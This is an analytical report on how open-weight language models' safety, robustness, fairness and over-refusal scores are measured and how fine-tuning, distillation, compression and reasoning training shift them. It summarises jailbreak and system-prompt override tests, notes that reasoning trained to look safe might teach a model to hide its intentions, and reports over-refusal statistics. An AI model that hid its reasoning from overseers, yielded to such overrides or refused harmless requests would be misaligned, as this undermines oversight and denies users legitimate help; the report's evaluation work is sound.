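| gpt-oss | No | No | Brief description |
| Gemma 4 | Yes | No | Description by type |
| Qwen 3.5 | Yes, for several sizes | No | A few highlights |
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes | Published |

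Outsiders can't compare gpt-oss before and after safety training. OpenAI says it trained the models to refuse prohibited requests, resist jailbreaks and put system instructions ahead of a user's, but it does not publish the training examples. If the models refuse too much, nobody outside the company can tell which part of this training is responsible.

Outsiders can compare Gemma 4's base and tuned versions, but the post-training data serve several aims. Google DeepMind removed unsafe and toxic answers from the data and added examples that encourage the model to hedge or refuse when it might otherwise invent facts. Both measures could affect how often the model refuses. If the tuned version refuses more often than the base version, an outsider might attribute the difference to safety tuning when the cause was training for factual accuracy.

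Base models are also an imperfect baseline for measuring the effects of tuning. Qwen describes its 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 base model as "pre-trained only", but trained it to handle the markers that separate turns in a chat so that others could adapt it efficiently. Gemma's base and tuned versions end their output with different markers, so a tester has to change the format along with the model. The experiments on overconfidence showed that the chat format alone can account for much of a difference between base and tuned models.

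Some safety work happens before the base model exists. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, and Google filtered Gemma's to reduce unsafe output. Filtering may also remove useful knowledge, and a comparison of the base and tuned versions will miss that loss because it is already in the base model. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that discarded many harmless documents, though it needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. They add that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered, which makes results hard to compare. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for tendencies such as toxicity.

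### What the model cards report

Developers publish a model card with a model to describe its uses, tests and limits. The next table covers the gpt-oss card, the Gemma 4 report, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* card, and the cards for the Qwen 3.5 models with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters.

| Property | gpt-oss | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: accuracy | Figures | Figures | Figures |
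| Reliability: invented facts | Figures | In words | Figures for image questions |
| Reliability: calibration | None | None | None |
| Reliability: over-refusal | None | In words | None |
| Robustness: jailbreaks | Figures | None | None |
| Robustness: reworded requests | None | None | None |
| Safety: harmful answers | Figures | In words | None |
| Fairness: stereotypes | Figures | Advice to developers | None |
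| Fairness: accuracy by language | Figures for 14 languages | Average for text, figures for speech | Averages |

All three developers publish long tables of accuracy scores, but none reports calibration or sensitivity to rewording. Google describes Gemma 4's safety as a major improvement on Gemma 3, with "minimal policy violations" and few unjustified refusals, but gives no figures, so readers can't check how much safety improved or what got worse as a result. On fairness, Google encourages developers who use the model to monitor bias themselves. Qwen's model cards focus on capability. Their closest measure of safety is a secure coding test, on which the largest model scored 68.3.

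OpenAI's card is the most informative of these, and it shows how much a model's safety score depends on the test. The larger gpt-oss model avoided unsafe answers 100% of the time on an older set of requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing, but only 69.2% of the time on a newer set with longer and less direct conversations. From the older set alone, readers might have concluded that the model had almost no room for improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that this set has become too easy to be informative.

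The card also shows a wide gap between safety and reliability. Without web access, the larger model answered 16.8% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, which leaves about 5% unattempted. SimpleQA is a hard test, so these figures don't estimate everyday accuracy. But the model rarely declined questions it couldn't answer, so it isn't cautious in general, even if it refuses harmful requests well.

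The fairness figures come from BBQ, the stereotype test described earlier.

| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous questions | Accuracy, unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 87% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79% | 89% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 82% | 95% |

OpenAI describes its two gpt-oss models and o4-mini as about equal on BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias. The larger gpt-oss model scored 5 points higher than o4-mini on questions where "unknown" was the right answer and 5 points lower on the others, which could simply mean that it chose "unknown" more often. The model card omits BBQ's bias score, so it doesn't show whether the errors followed stereotypes.

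The card's capability results contain better evidence of unequal service. On a knowledge test that professionals translated into 14 languages, gpt-oss-120B scored 85.9% in Spanish and 62.4% in Yoruba at the high reasoning level. At the low level, the gap grew from 23.5 points to 30.9. Reducing the reasoning effort to save money would therefore make the model less fair to Yoruba speakers as well as less accurate. Google and Qwen publish averages for their multilingual knowledge tests, which would hide a gap like this. The gap may come mostly from pretraining, since the web has far more Spanish text than Yoruba.

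Outsiders with enough computing power can measure many of the scores that model cards leave out. Deniz and colleagues, for example, measured over-refusal for gpt-oss and safety, jailbreak and privacy scores for Qwen, all of which are missing from the models' own cards. A missing score is therefore a smaller obstacle than missing training data.

### A bare model and a hosted service

Companies that host models usually surround them with other safeguards, such as a system prompt, filters that check requests and answers, and staff who close the accounts of people who misuse the service. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of this automatically. OpenAI calls its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems around the model.

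A filter changes both error rates without changing the model. Let H be the bare model's harmful compliance rate and O its over-refusal rate. If the filter stops a share f₁ of the harmful answers and blocks a share f₀ of the harmless requests that the model would have answered, then

H_service = H · (1 − f₁)

O_service = O + (1 − O) · f₀.

Suppose a hypothetical model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones, and a service runs it behind a filter that blocks 80% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The service then gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests and refuses about 7.9% of harmless ones. It looks like a more heavily safety-tuned model, but the weights are unchanged, and the model solves equations just as well when the filter lets the question through. Someone who compared this service with an unfiltered open-weight model would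 mistake the filter's effect for an effect of safety tuning.

Google tested Gemma 4 without safety filters, which is the right choice for learning about the model itself, but products that include a filter will behave differently. The hosted version of a model can differ in other ways too. Qwen offers its largest Qwen 3.5 model as a service called Qwen3.5-Plus, with built-in tools and a longer default input limit, so testing the service is not quite the same as testing the downloadable weights.

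OpenAI chose not to train the gpt-oss models' written reasoning to look safe, because such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. The reasoning can therefore contain material that breaks OpenAI's own safety rules, and OpenAI advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered. A tester who scores only the final answer will find a lower rate of harmful output than one who scores everything the model writes. The final-answer score suits a service that hides the reasoning, while the full-output score suits someone running the model without such a service around it.

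System prompts may also protect an open-weight model less well. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tries to make the model say "access granted" when the system prompt forbids it. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78.0% of the time and the smaller one 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. All three did about equally well against known jailbreaks. OpenAI warns that system prompts may give developers less protection against jailbreaks of gpt-oss than they give OpenAI with o4-mini.

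If testers find a serious fault in a hosted model, the company can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI can't recall the open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. People with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, so the scores on a model card apply only to the version the developer released.

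## Do the scores still hold after a released model is fine-tuned, distilled or compressed?

A model's scores often change when someone modifies it, and the size and direction of the change depend on the model and the method. Further training can make a model less safe or less fair even when the training data is harmless. This matters because many people run a modified copy instead of the model the developer tested.

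Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, collected details of 834,963 models from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of language models. Of these, 50,465 were small add-ons that adapt an existing model, most often one from the Qwen or Llama family. This count excludes copies whose makers retrained every parameter. Hugging Face doesn't require a standard model card, so a copy's page may not name the original model or the training data. Unless someone tests the copy, its users have only the original's scores to judge it by.

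### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, usually to improve it at one task. Taraghi and colleagues made 264 fine-tuned copies of four assistants, using four methods that train very few parameters: LoRA, IA³, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning. IA³ rescales some of the network's internal signals. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning leave the network unchanged and train a string of artificial tokens that comes before every request.

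The team trained each copy on about 20,800 ordinary chat examples. They discarded 10 copies that failed to run properly and 19 that had become much worse at conversation. They tested the other 235 on 330 harmful requests and on a corrected version of BBQ, the stereotype test. Safety fell by 2.6 points on average, which was not statistically significant, but the change varied widely across the four models.

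| Model | Safe answers before | Accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions before | Safety after fine-tuning | Fairness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.9% | 57% | Little change | Accuracy fell, by 30 points or more in the worst quarter of cases |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.9% | 95% | Small gain | Little change on average |
| Gemma 7B | 92.1% | 28% | Fell in all 11 categories of harm | Accuracy fell, and so did bias on ambiguous questions |
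| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 66% | Varied most between copies | Accuracy fell |

A tester who checked only safety would have concluded that fine-tuning hardly affected Llama. For Mistral, the average change in safety is a poor guide to any one fine-tuned copy, because the changes had a standard deviation of 14.8 points. One copy could be much safer than the original and another much less safe.

Safety also depended on the fine-tuning method. LoRA and IA³ usually preserved it or slightly improved it, while P-Tuning lowered it in every category of harm. The riskier methods are rare. Of the 49,982 add-ons whose settings the team could read, 48,007 used LoRA and only 1,088 used Prompt-Tuning or P-Tuning.

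Safety fell especially steeply on some types of request, including those for child abuse material and adult content, where the original models had averaged 98% and 92%. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since a score near 100% has little room to rise, but that can't explain the steep drop on fraud, where the original models had averaged only 68%.

Safety and fairness moved together in one model family and apart in another. To measure bias, BBQ uses

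b = 2 · (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1,

and multiplies b by the error rate when the questions are ambiguous. Among the Mistral copies, the safer ones tended to be more accurate and less biased. Among the Gemma copies, the safer ones tended to be more biased, which Taraghi and colleagues describe as a trade-off.

However, the Gemma copies on average scored lower on safety, accuracy and measured bias on ambiguous questions. A model that names people at random has a bias score of b = 0, so a lower score may reflect damage rather than fairness. The Gemma result also comes from 16 combinations of method and settings, not the 24 used for each other model, because the team could not run DPO on Gemma.

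The team then trained 96 more copies on programming examples. Safety fell significantly, as did accuracy on ambiguous questions. The drop in safety did not differ significantly from the drop after comparable chat training.

### Models for medicine, law and finance

Fine-tuning can also change how truthful a model is outside the field it trained on. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) used LoRA to train three small assistants on medical, legal or financial questions, with three random seeds for each combination of model and field. The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests that each model did not refuse and its TruthfulQA score, which here measures how much probability the model gives to true answers.

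| Measure and model | Before | After medical training | After legal training | After financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Gemma 2 2B | 53.1% | 46.2% | 52.3% | 47.5% |
| Truthfulness, Llama 3.2 1B | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Truthfulness, TinyLlama 1B | 37.4% | 36.7% | 37.0% | 35.5% |
| Harmful requests not refused, Gemma 2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Harmful requests not refused, Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
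| Harmful requests not refused, TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The same legal and financial data made Llama slightly more truthful and Gemma less truthful. Refusals weakened a little in both models, most in Gemma after medical training. TinyLlama refused nothing before training, so this test could not show whether training made it less safe. Adding misleading statements to the training data had no consistent effect on truthfulness or refusals.

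An earlier version of the paper reported that Llama failed to refuse 70% of the harmful requests after legal training. The scoring program had missed many refusals because it searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, while the fine-tuned model often typed a curly one. After Paramkusham corrected the search, the figure fell to 10.2%. The corrected method still counts any answer without a listed phrase as a failure to refuse, even if the answer contains nothing harmful.

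The study provides little evidence about fairness. It used only 100 BBQ questions, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, and the scores for Gemma and Llama changed by 3 points or less.

### Keeping refusals through later training

One precaution is *replay*, which mixes safety examples into the new training data. But when Paramkusham tested it, the share of harmful requests that Gemma and Llama failed to refuse rose by another 9.6 percentage points on average, and by 44.7 points for Gemma after medical training. The results also varied widely with the random seed. In three otherwise identical runs with financial data, Gemma failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of the requests.

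The choice of safety examples probably explains much of this. They were preferred answers from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations, and most were helpful answers rather than refusals. When Gemma was trained on such answers alone, the rate at which it failed to refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. The legal and financial replay runs also used over four times as much domain data as the runs without replay, but the medical runs used the same amount with and without replay.

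Replaying actual refusals has the opposite effect. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another. Without replay, both models ended up less safe than they began. The replay set contained 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers, which the team mixed with 5,000 examples for each task. The training minimised

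L = L_task + β · L_answers + α · L_match.

L_answers is low when the model reproduces the written refusals and helpful answers. L_match is low when its scores for each possible next token stay close to the original model's. For Mistral, setting α or β to zero shows what each part does.

| Replay method | Change in harmful requests answered | Change in hard harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
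| Written answers only (α = 0, β = 1) | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| Matching the original only (α = 1, β = 0) | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results, both methods removed about one point of harmful compliance for each extra point of over-refusal. Matching the original model is therefore not a better trade, although they emphasise that it prevents most of the loss of safety with far less over-refusal. It suits a developer who was satisfied with the original, because it keeps the model's behaviour close to the original's. When the researchers combined the two methods, task scores barely changed, so someone who tested only the new tasks would have missed the over-refusal.

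### Comparing safety at a useful level of accuracy

A fine-tuned copy can look safe because the training hardly changed it. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should first choose training settings that achieve a goal on the new task, as most practitioners do, and then measure safety.

One study used LoRA to train four Llama and Qwen models on five datasets, making five passes through each, and tested the resulting models on 1,840 harmful requests. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and less common later, while accuracy on the new task kept rising. A study that stopped training after one pass might therefore report a loss of safety that the finished model would not have.

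The team also tested SafeLoRA, a method for preserving safety. It uses the difference in weights between a base model and its tuned version as a guide to what makes the model safe. When a fine-tuning update differs too much from that guide, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that matches it. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on school mathematics.

| Version | Accuracy in mathematics | Harmful answers |
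|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest copy | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate copy | 67.8% | 3.2% |

Ordinary LoRA added 22.5 points of accuracy, and the safest SafeLoRA copy kept only 3.8 of them. That copy gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time, but it would be no use to anyone who needed at least 65% accuracy. Among copies that were accurate enough, SafeLoRA still did better, with 3.2% harmful answers against 6.9% for LoRA. With Qwen 3 8B and a set of science questions, however, even the most accurate SafeLoRA copy was less accurate than the LoRA copy and gave more harmful answers.

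A safety test can be unreliable even when researchers set a goal for accuracy. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen 3 4B answered almost everything with a single letter. The judge model labelled many of those letters unsafe, so Qwen appeared to give harmful answers to 48.7% of the requests, up from 27.0%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether answers are coherent before trusting a safety score. Taraghi's team took a similar precaution by removing the copies that had become poor at conversation.

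The choice of harmful requests used for testing can also reverse the conclusion about whether further training made a model safer. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B seemed safer than the original on one public set of requests and less safe on another.

### Distillation and a robustness score of 2.6

Distillation usually trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Deniz and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a model of the same architecture that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model. The distilled model scored 2.6 out of 100 for adversarial robustness, against 56.9 for Llama. The table includes two other models distilled from R1. Higher scores are better in every row.

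| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-distilled Llama 3.1 8B | R1-distilled Qwen 2.5 14B | R1-distilled Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 56.9 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 65.6 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 79.4 | 10.0 | 30.5 | 86.4 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 55.4 | 43.9 | 46.3 | 59.4 |
| Safety alignment | 96.6 | 73.4 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| Hallucination | 62.0 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 54.3 |
| Fairness | 65.7 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
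| Over-refusal | 90.3 | 89.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 |

Another distillation method, IDA, which produced the Cogito models, did much less damage. It lowered adversarial robustness moderately in Llama 3.1 8B and raised it in Qwen 2.5 14B.

#### The entropy explanation

Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

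H = −Σ p(y) · log p(y).

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. In R1 distillation, the smaller model (the student) learned only from text that R1 (the teacher) had written, by minimising

L = −log p_student(teacher's text | request).

This loss is lowest when the student gives the teacher's exact words a probability of 1. According to this explanation, the student's probabilities become so concentrated that a small change in the request can change its answer. A further training stage could have corrected this by having the student generate its own text and moving its probabilities for that text towards the teacher's. But that method requires both models to split text into the same tokens, and R1 and its students split it differently.

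The argument has a gap, because this loss doesn't generally drive entropy to zero. Suppose that the teacher answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. If p is the student's probability of "yes", its average loss is

−0.6 · log p − 0.4 · log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.6. A student that sees enough examples should therefore learn the teacher's uncertainty. Entropy could still collapse if the student memorised a small number of fixed answers, but confirming that would require measuring the entropy.

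The distilled Qwen 3 model is also hard to reconcile with this account, because it too learned from R1 but scored 65.6. Either its training differed in some important way, or learning only from the teacher's text isn't enough to cause a collapse.

#### Evidence from 50 prompts

To support their explanation, Deniz and colleagues compared the models' internal states. They gave each model 50 misleadingly altered sentences from a sentiment test and recorded the activity of its last layer just before it began to answer. If u and v are the lists of numbers recorded from two models, their similarity is

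cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Original model | Similarity after R1 distillation | Similarity after IDA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The standard error of the R1 figure for Llama is only about 0.02, so the difference from IDA is real and not a result of using too few prompts. R1 distillation clearly changed these internal states a great deal.

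But the test doesn't measure entropy or sensitivity to small changes. A reasoning model starts by writing out its reasoning, while an ordinary assistant starts with its answer, so their internal states just before the first word could differ even if both were perfectly robust. Similarity to the original doesn't predict robustness well either, since the IDA version of Qwen had a similarity of only 0.53 and was more robust than the original. A better test would compare each model's state and entropy on the same sentence before and after the alteration.

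#### Answers that the scorer could not read

The score of 2.6 is too low for brittleness to explain convincingly. Eight of the test's ten parts have two possible answers and the other two have three, so random guessing would score about 47%. If a model got 97% of two-way questions wrong, swapping its answers would make almost all of them right.

Most of the answers were more likely missing or in a form the scoring program could not read. The tests cut off every response at 2,048 tokens, and a reasoning model can use all of them before it reaches an answer. Reporting the share of readable answers and the accuracy on unaltered sentences would show whether this happened.

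The drop in safety alignment from 96.6 to 73.4 is better evidence of a real change, because those tests score whatever the model writes. But the two Llama models may not be the same model before and after distillation. If DeepSeek started from Meta's base model and the comparison used Meta's finished assistant, the distilled model never had Meta's safety tuning, so distillation could not have removed it.

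### From a small teacher to a larger student

Some properties can also pass from a smaller model to a larger one. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, trained a model with 14 million parameters and used its answers to train one with 410 million. They also tried training one or both models specifically for the property under study. For fairness, for example, the task was to predict people's incomes, and the training minimised the average of

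prediction error + λ · (a − ā) · f(x),

where f(x) is the prediction, a is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other, ā is the average of a, and λ sets the weight on fairness. The extra term discourages predictions that vary with sex.

The table shows whether the larger student did better than its small teacher.

| Trained for the property | Fairness | Robustness to unusual styles | Robustness to misleading changes | Privacy |
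|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A distilled student can become more robust or fairer without surpassing its teacher. When only the teacher was trained to resist misleading changes, the teacher's accuracy on altered text rose from 71% to 78%. The student also improved, but did not overtake the teacher. Likewise, a fairer teacher produced a fairer student, but the student was no fairer than the teacher.

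Privacy is different because the test measures how much of a model's own training data it can reproduce, and larger models memorise more. Private text made up 14% of what testers tried to extract from the privacy-trained teacher, compared with 26% for a student with privacy training and 44% for a student without it.

Training for fairness or for resistance to misleading changes lowered task accuracy by no more than 1.5%, but the models were tiny and did narrow tasks. The student also no longer did better than its teacher when the teacher had 70 million parameters and both models were trained to resist misleading changes. The study shows that developers can't assume a student will inherit fairness without being trained for it, but it doesn't show how modern assistants would behave.

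### Reasoning training

Training a released model to reason at length can make it less safe and less helpful. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. After reasoning training, the models were notably less helpful and harmless, and they cost much more to run. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, too, the reasoning model gave far more harmful answers than the chat model it came from.

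The team reduced these drawbacks without retraining by limiting how much the model reasons before it answers, using modes called Zero-Thinking, Less-Thinking and Summary-Thinking. If the model gives safer answers again when it reasons less, the training can't have erased its ability to give them, and the long reasoning itself must be part of the cause.

Many open-weight reasoning models were trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, so their reasoning training was also distillation. Comparing such a model with the model it started from can't separate the effect of learning to reason from the effect of copying another model.

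### Compression

Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. One method, low-rank factorization, replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thinner ones. A table with n rows and m columns has n · m weights, while the two thinner tables together have r · (n + m), where r is a number the developer chooses. With n = m = 4,096 and r = 1,024, factorization reduces about 16.8 million weights to 8.4 million.

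In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2026) used three versions of this method to halve the size of the Llama 2 13B base model. The compressed models were worse at judging whether an action is wrong, by up to 40% when the prompt included no examples. Fairness, measured by income predictions for different groups, stayed close to the original model's with one version and declined with the other two.

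The compressed models reproduced fewer email addresses from a well-known collection of company emails, but they more often revealed personal details that a user had mentioned earlier in the conversation. Asante and colleagues attribute these leaks to damaged safety mechanisms, but that explanation is hard to accept for a base model, which has not had safety tuning.

Robustness to misleading changes usually improved, but the measure is the drop in accuracy between ordinary and altered sentences. If a model falls from 90% to 60% and its compressed copy falls from 70% to 50%, the copy counts as more robust because its drop is smaller, even though it is less accurate on both.

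Developers often fine-tune a compressed model to recover lost accuracy, which adds another untested change. The same team fine-tuned uncompressed Llama 2 models on mathematics and programming. After mathematics training, the 7-billion-parameter base model labelled 91.8% of immoral acts "not wrong" when the prompt contained a jailbreak, up from 10.2%. A model that always answered "not wrong" would score 100% on this measure, so the rise may partly reflect a new tendency to give that answer regardless of the act.

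Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. In its simplest form, it replaces a weight w with s · round(w/s), where s is the step size. With s = 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Each rounding error is small, but together they could change the outcome when a decision is close. Requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, like those Larsen found, are therefore a sensible place to look for changes.

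Asante and colleagues followed a 2024 study of quantization and pruning (which removes weights) by Hong and colleagues in choosing Llama 2 models. Those models are now several generations old, so tests on them can't settle how quantization affects current ones. Paramkusham's results don't settle it either, because the tests ran at 16 bits, although the original weights were in 4-bit form during most of the training.

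### Effects of each modification on the four properties

A dash in the table means these studies give no clear result for that property. The robustness results come from accuracy on altered text, not from flip rates.

| Modification | Reliability | Robustness | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Usually better on the new task; truthfulness changed by −7 to +2 points | – | From small gains to clear losses, depending on model and method | Accuracy on BBQ usually fell |
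| Fine-tuning on several tasks in turn | Over-refusal rose sharply in Mistral when refusals were replayed | – | Worse without replay | – |
| Distillation from R1 | More factual errors in Llama | Collapsed in two of three models, perhaps because of unreadable answers | Lower in Llama, though the comparison may not be before and after | Slightly lower in Llama |
| Training a larger model on a smaller one's answers | Little loss of task accuracy | Student usually better than teacher | – | Student better only when both models trained for fairness |
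| Reasoning training | Less helpful | – | Less safe | – |
| Low-rank compression | – | Usually a smaller drop on altered text | – | Unchanged or worse, depending on the method |
| Quantization of current models | – | – | – | – |
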